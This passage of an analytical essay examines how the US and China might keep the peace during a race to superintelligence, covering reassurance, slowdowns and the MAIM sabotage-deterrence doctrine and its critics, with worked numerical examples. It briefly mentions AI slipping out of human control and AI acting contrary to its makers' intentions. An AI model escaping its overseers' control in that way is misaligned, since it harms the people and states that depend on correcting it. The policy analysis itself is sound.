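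In their other example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore decides to build. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent would reverse that decision, even though the United States would still face a 5 percent chance of being deceived.

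### Talks and shared gains

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Talks alone are weak evidence of good intentions because a hostile government can say the same things as a friendly one. Even so, Patell and Guest think regular meetings can help officials notice when the other side's aims are changing, find out whether their own assurances are believed, and negotiate stronger commitments such as inspections. A leader that never asked might not learn that its assurances had failed until its rival attacked.

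Talks could also cover how to share what AI produces. Patell and Guest mention progress against disease, which would benefit China as well as the United States. A follower that gains from the leader's success has more to lose by attacking the leader.

How the two sides split the savings from peace can make a large difference. In the earlier example with a war cost of 0.2, suppose the leader's war cost is also 0.2, so that peace saves the two sides a combined 0.4 of the stake each year. If the leader keeps all of the savings, the follower fights once it expects its later chance of winning to fall below 0.42. That threshold drops to 0.22 if they split the savings equally, and to 0.02 if the follower keeps everything.

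The follower would still have to believe that the sharing would continue. The leader could easily cancel a yearly payment, but it could not take back a medicine once foreign factories knew how to make it. European powers once shared gains in a similar way, which they called compensation. Fearon notes that a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack. Transferring AI technology to China would follow the same principle, but it would also help China's armed forces and contradict current American policy.

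### Spending a lead on a slower pace

A leader can also reassure its rival by letting the lead shrink. If it is seven months ahead and stops improving its models, the follower catches up in seven months. If it continues at half the follower's speed, the lead lasts 14 months. Aschenbrenner has suggested that the United States might "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. He was concerned about losing control of AI, but slowing down would also give a frightened rival less reason to attack.

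A leader can reassure a follower more credibly by slowing down than by spending money, because an aggressive leader would willingly pay to look peaceful but would not want to give up the advantage it hoped to use. Fearon similarly observes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit the sources of its own strength, because doing so may prevent an attack.

A slower pace also divides a large shift in power into smaller ones. In the example with a war cost of 0.2, the follower fights if its chance of winning is about to drop from 0.5 to 0.1 in one year. If the chance falls by 0.05 a year for eight years, the follower is not better off fighting in any year. But the leader must concede three-quarters of the disputed stake in the first year, and the share declines gradually to half in the sixth. A leader that slowed its AI research while pressing its rival on every other issue could still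 provoke a war.

The follower might not believe the slowdown is real. It can see which models the leader releases but not what the leader keeps to itself, so a pause in releases is weak evidence that development has slowed. The leader would also keep its chips, and with several times the follower's computing power it might rebuild its lead quickly. A convincing slowdown would probably have to include limits on computing power that China could check.

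The leader also fears that the follower will use the time to overtake it. If that happened, the United States would be the one wondering whether to fight before it was too late. It could reduce this risk by slowing only as long as China slowed too, or by stopping while it still had a small lead. Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, which suggests that the second approach would be hard to agree on at home.

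## Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

A leader might also hold back because its rivals threaten to damage its AI projects if it doesn't. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, released in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

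Proponents of deterrence by sabotage argue that a follower has two reasons to fear a leader's project. The leader could use a vastly stronger AI against the follower, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They conclude that a great power would not accept a large disadvantage in AI and would disable a threatening project before the leader finished it. Every state would know this about its rivals, so none would dare to bid openly for dominance.

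The follower would escalate in steps, beginning with spying, then covertly interfering with the training of the leader's models, then launching open cyberattacks, and, as a last resort, physically attacking data centres or widening the conflict beyond AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the leader a chance to back down.

The paper predicts that states will behave this way and recommends ways to make their threats more orderly. Rivals would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, agree on inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also deliberately leave their AI projects open to sabotage, because heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

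### What the threat has to achieve

To deter a bid for dominance, the follower must be able to detect it in time and set it back far enough to matter. Sabotage must also prevent more harm to the follower than retaliation would cause, or the leader will assume the follower is bluffing. Finally, the leader must expect that the follower won't sabotage it if it holds back.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks it 70 percent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If both are true, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 percent.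 Because the second claim requires attacks that cause a delay, this figure does not measure how often the threat alone would keep the peace.

A leader can believe the threat and still go ahead. Suppose a successful bid would be worth 400 to the leader, and developing AI at a pace its rival tolerates would be worth 100. If sabotage has a 60 percent chance of defeating the bid, bidding is worth 0.4 × 400 = 160, so the leader bids even though it expects an attack. The follower could deter it by raising sabotage's chance of success above 75 percent. It could also threaten damage beyond the AI project. Another 80 in damage would cut the value of bidding from 160 to 80, and the leader would hold back. But if the leader thought there was a 50 percent chance that the follower would wreck its projects even if it held back, restraint would be worth only 50, and it would bid.

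In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also doubts that the prospect of delay alone would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world. If delay is not enough, the follower would have to threaten punishment as well as denial, which makes escalation more likely.

### The gap at which sabotage pays

One early objection was that the gap might never grow large enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointed out that China was only about six months behind and that AI might keep advancing without a sudden jump. A reader defending the proposal replied that this was consistent with the proposal, since neither side would have much reason to attack if the gap stayed small. The reader added that if AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a large difference in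 ability.

A larger gap gives the follower more to fear, but it also makes sabotage less likely to work. The leader's AI may be good enough to block a cyberattack, or the leader may already have the models and weapons it wanted. The invented figures below combine the two effects. They measure the gap in months of progress at the old, ordinary speed. The follower values the loss of its independence at 500, as in the first section.

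| Gap | Chance that the leader subjugates the follower if nobody interferes | Chance that sabotage prevents it | Expected saving from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 80% | 8 |
| 7 months | 10% | 70% | 35 |
| 12 months | 30% | 60% | 90 |
| 24 months | 60% | 40% | 120 |
| 36 months | 80% | 15% | 60 |
| 60 months | 95% | 2% | 10 |

If the follower expects 70 units of damage from retaliation, it gains from sabotage when the gap is between about 10 and 34 months. That expected damage is equivalent to a 0.7 percent risk of a nuclear war that would do 10,000 units of damage. If the risk is 1.2 percent, the expected damage rises to 120 units and the range of gaps at which the follower gains from sabotage nearly disappears. Whether such a range exists therefore depends on how confident the follower is that it can avoid nuclear escalation.

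The lower limit matters less if the follower's main fear is that the leader will lose control of its AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, argues that even allies would have reason to worry about this. A follower with that fear might sabotage a rival even if the two were level. To be consistent, it would have to hold back its own projects too.

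The same reader suggested that theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Stealing a model does no visible damage, so the leader would have less reason to retaliate.

### How long the interval lasts

Suppose the follower starts seven months behind and continues at the old speed, while the leader's research accelerates to *m* times that speed. The gap then grows by *m* − 1 months every month. With the limits of 10 and 34 months from the example, the follower has this long to act:

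| Leader's research speed (*m*) | Sabotage begins to pay after | Sabotage stops paying after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 27 months |
| 4 | 1 month | 9 months |
| 10 | 10 days | 3 months |
| 28 | 3 days | 1 month |
| 100 | 1 day | 8 days |

A follower that needed three months to recognise the bid, decide on an attack and carry it out would be too late if research sped up more than tenfold. Abecassis thinks the decisive stage could pass too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Delaney considers that range the most favourable for sabotage, because a faster change could take China by surprise and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

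The follower can shorten its delay by preparing early. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands are already responsible for spying on rivals and planning cyberattacks. But an agency can lose its secret access to a rival's network when the rival changes its software, and it still needs political leaders to approve any attack it has prepared.

The leader can also shorten the dangerous interval by moving faster. If superintelligence would let it block any attack, it is safest once it has passed the upper limit, so the threat of sabotage gives it a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to slow the leader instead, because a leader that feared sabotage would have to spend money and time on protection. Both effects are plausible. A leader that had already protected its data centres would have the most to gain from hurrying.

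### Whether a follower could see the bid

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that threatening sabotage could fail as a deterrent because it is hard to see what a rival's data centres are training. The easiest things to watch are chips, computing power and data centres, but progress may come from a new algorithm or a way of learning from less data. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials partly for this reason. A spy agency also has to follow many developers, some spread over several sites.

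Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance and attack. It might also miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. Governments would have reasons to encourage this second error by hiding their progress or releasing false information about it.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real bids are rare. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that the leader is making a bid. The follower's agencies detect 90 percent of real bids, but they also raise an alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is right is

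0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent

If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, an alarm would be correct 83 percent of the time. Without inspections, successful deterrence would make alarms less reliable. If the threat of sabotage reduced the chance of a real bid to 1 percent, only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. They are right that a frightened government might attack on bad intelligence even without MAIM. But a doctrine that treats sabotage as a normal response could make it easier to attack on a doubtful alarm, so inspections would have to begin before governments came to rely on the doctrine.

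Espionage creates another difficulty, because an agent who can find out how advanced a model is may also be able to steal it. The leader will want to keep such agents out even if it accepts that its rival needs reassurance. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones. This helps deterrence while the United States leads, because China then has to be able to detect a bid for dominance. Better security in American laboratories would protect the lead but make it harder for China to observe.

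### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the line a state must not cross is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development carried out entirely by AI systems. In Hendrycks's example, thousands of AIs design the next generation without people. AI that only assists human researchers would be acceptable.

Developers could approach this line gradually, as their systems took over one research task after another. No single step would seem to justify an attack, so the leader might cross the line before its rival decided to act. Delaney calls even self-improvement a fuzzy, continuous threshold. Abecassis adds that a model built for programming will probably also be better at AI research, and that developers themselves can't predict exactly what their next model will do. They may also find ways to extend its abilities after training, which would make earlier tests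 of the finished model out of date.

Defenders of MAIM answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of NATO countries, which have never said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian aircraft flying near them. He thinks Russia would fly more aggressively if it knew nothing would happen.

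The American example also counts against the proposal. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, set out in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American AI. If an ambiguous nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may also protect data centres.

A vague line may also work less well for AI than for power grids. A state gains little by attacking a rival's grid in peacetime, so it has little reason to test how far it can go. AI developers profit from every improvement, and their governments also hope for military benefits. They would keep moving towards the line unless someone stopped them, and each step that drew no response would lead them to think the real limit was further away.

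Abecassis would move the line back to something inspectors can see, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. This would leave far more time to respond. But the scheme would then aim to prevent advanced AI altogether, rather than only the last and most dangerous step, and countries would lose or delay many of AI's benefits.

Getting the inspections is itself a problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the follower needs inspections to know when its threat applies. The follower could instead threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but he doubts that states would give in to such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to begin with a loose threat backed by espionage, then agree on inspections because both sides prefer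 them to a hidden race. They accept that inspections could support lines drawn earlier, with a wider safety margin, so part of their disagreement with Abecassis is about whether the threat or the inspections come first.

### How long a setback would last

Sabotage might delay the leader only briefly. Wildeford and Delaney note that the leader could rebuild a damaged data centre or move training to another one. Developers also save versions of a model during training, so they could return to an earlier one if they noticed interference. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

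The follower would need to disable far more than 11 percent of the leader's computing power to equalise the two. Segal reported that the United States had five times as much computing power as China. Losing 11 percent would have left it with nearly four and a half times as much, and losing half would have left it with two and a half times as much. The two countries would have been equal only if the United States had lost 80 percent.

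Hendrycks and Khoja think the leader is more fragile than this suggests. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best AI hardware depend on a few producers, so a powerful state could interrupt them for months or years. Delaney adds that China could tamper with American models, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then refuse to trust the models in a war, even if development had hardly slowed.

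The follower could also repeat the attack. If each attack sets the leader back two months and the follower can attack every six months, the leader makes only four months of progress in that time. A follower that starts seven months behind would then catch up in 21 months. But if the leader retaliates just as effectively, both sides slow down by a third and the seven-month lag remains.

Abecassis has seen something like the second outcome in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. In the games he encountered, espionage, cyberattacks and even missile strikes failed to stop development. He describes this as a limited sample, and the results depend on what the organisers assume sabotage can do.

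Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a delay would be useful even if the leader never gave up, because the leader would have to pay for protection and both sides would have time to negotiate. They also think a leader that kept hardening its projects and refused all inspections would reveal its intentions, but this inference is unreliable because a leader that wanted only to protect its companies from thieves would harden them too.

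The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a leader has little reason to obey the threat, because it loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or the follower attacks. This objection is strong if the follower demands a halt to all advanced AI. It is weaker if the follower objects only to fully automated AI research, because a leader that complied could keep selling and improving its other systems. A leader may be more willing to accept this narrower demand, but compliance is harder to check, which may make the threat harder to enforce.

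### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance in which both sides have a secure second strike, but the two threats work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| What the state threatens | Destruction of the attacker's country | Damage to an AI project, with possible escalation |
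| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival judges too dangerous |
| When the state acts | After an attack begins | Before the leader gains its advantage |
| How visible the trigger is | Sensors usually detect missiles in flight | Much of the evidence is inside data centres |
| What the response achieves | Almost certain devastation | A delay of uncertain length |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |

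Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that most of them are absent or doubtful in MAIM. The features include a clear line, good visibility, certainty about who attacked, retaliatory forces that survive, and a shared understanding of the rules. Unlike missiles, AI may also act without anyone ordering it to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject some of these comparisons. Because the follower acts first, it doesn't need forces that can survive an attack. It also doesn't matter whether the leader can identify the saboteur, as long as the leader expects sabotage from someone. This answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but not those about visibility, the unclear line or the uncertain effect of an attack, which all still matter for a preventive strike.

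They compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, although in that case the attacker was the stronger side.

A nuclear power can threaten retaliation and then do nothing for decades if nobody attacks. Under MAIM, a follower has to keep judging whether peaceful research has become a danger, and it must act on a forecast. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. MAIM makes such strikes part of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that the threats will hold for some years, until states can build something that inspectors can verify.

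### The charge that it invites war

The three RAND researchers worried most about how threats of sabotage would affect a crisis. Each government would examine the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, which could create what they called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted the threat of sabotage itself, because AI development in either country has hundreds of possible targets and neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons.

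Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a criticism of the race itself. They see the pursuit of total dominance as aggression and a threat to stop it as self-defence. They accept that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack, but argue that a known series of escalating responses makes this less likely because each side can signal its alarm before doing serious damage.

Small steps could reduce misunderstandings if both governments interpreted them the same way, but the leader might see a minor cyberattack as preparation for a larger one, especially during a crisis over Taiwan. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that training AI is normal behaviour today, unlike firing missiles at data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That could happen, but if only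 one government changed its mind, the other might regard a warning attack as an unprovoked act of war.

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. They would also disperse and protect their data centres and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

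These strategies make sabotage less likely to work. If protection halved the chances of success in the example above, the greatest expected saving would fall from 120 to 60. The follower would still lose 70 from retaliation, so it would no longer gain from sabotage, however large the capability gap. The effect on the likelihood of war would depend on the follower's other options. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might prefer open preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

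Mazarr thinks such desperation is unlikely because superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and don't see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. If they are right, the gap would stay too small to make sabotage worthwhile, and promises and resilience would be enough. But if AI research accelerated sharply, a leader that had spent years protecting its data centres would be much harder to stop.

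### More than two states

Russia complicates any arrangement between the United States and China. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first but will probably threaten sabotage anyway. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to carry out such a threat, since it can't otherwise compete.

The capability gap is different for each follower. If the United States and China advanced together in AI, each might be satisfied that the other had no dangerous lead, while both moved further ahead of Russia. Russia would then have a reason to threaten both. An agreement that two leaders found stable could therefore look to everyone else like a shared bid for dominance.

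More states watching a project would make a secret bid harder, but each could also sabotage a harmless project by mistake. If each state has a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year and they act independently, the yearly risk is about 4 percent with two states and nearly 10 percent with five. Attribution would also matter more. The threat of anonymous sabotage may deter a leader, but a leader that is attacked might retaliate against the wrong country.

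An international body could hold the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, with every member state able to disable it. No member could then use the shared chips to seize control without giving the others a chance to stop it. But any member could also shut the project down out of fear, by mistake or to extract concessions. Requiring several members to agree to a shutdown would prevent that, but they might agree too slowly to stop a fast bid for dominance.

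### Mutual sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, June 2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In the model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

In an example with invented payoffs, each of two countries gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage therefore raises a country's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other country refrains, and from 0 to 1 if the other sabotages too. Both countries therefore choose sabotage, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if neither had.

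Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish a betrayal later. The threat of punishment would be weak if one side expected to win so decisively that there would be no later round.

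The final version includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not follow its makers' intentions, which can create conditions for cooperation. In the example, suppose any sabotage leads to a more reckless race that leaves each country 2 points worse off. A country that sabotages alone now gets 2, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so neither wants to attack first. But if both are already attacking, each gets −1 and would get −2 by stopping alone. This version does not show how they would move from there to mutual restraint.

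MAIM is based on the assumption that the threat of sabotage would usually make sabotage unnecessary. But the countries in Root's basic game carry out sabotage, as did the players in Abecassis's exercises. The difference depends partly on the choices a model allows. In another mathematical model from RAND, each state chooses whether to accelerate its work on AGI, weighing the advantage of being first against the risks of losing control, misuse and war. A state that considered those risks severe might slow down without any threat from its rival, while one that cared mainly about being first might accelerate despite a threat.
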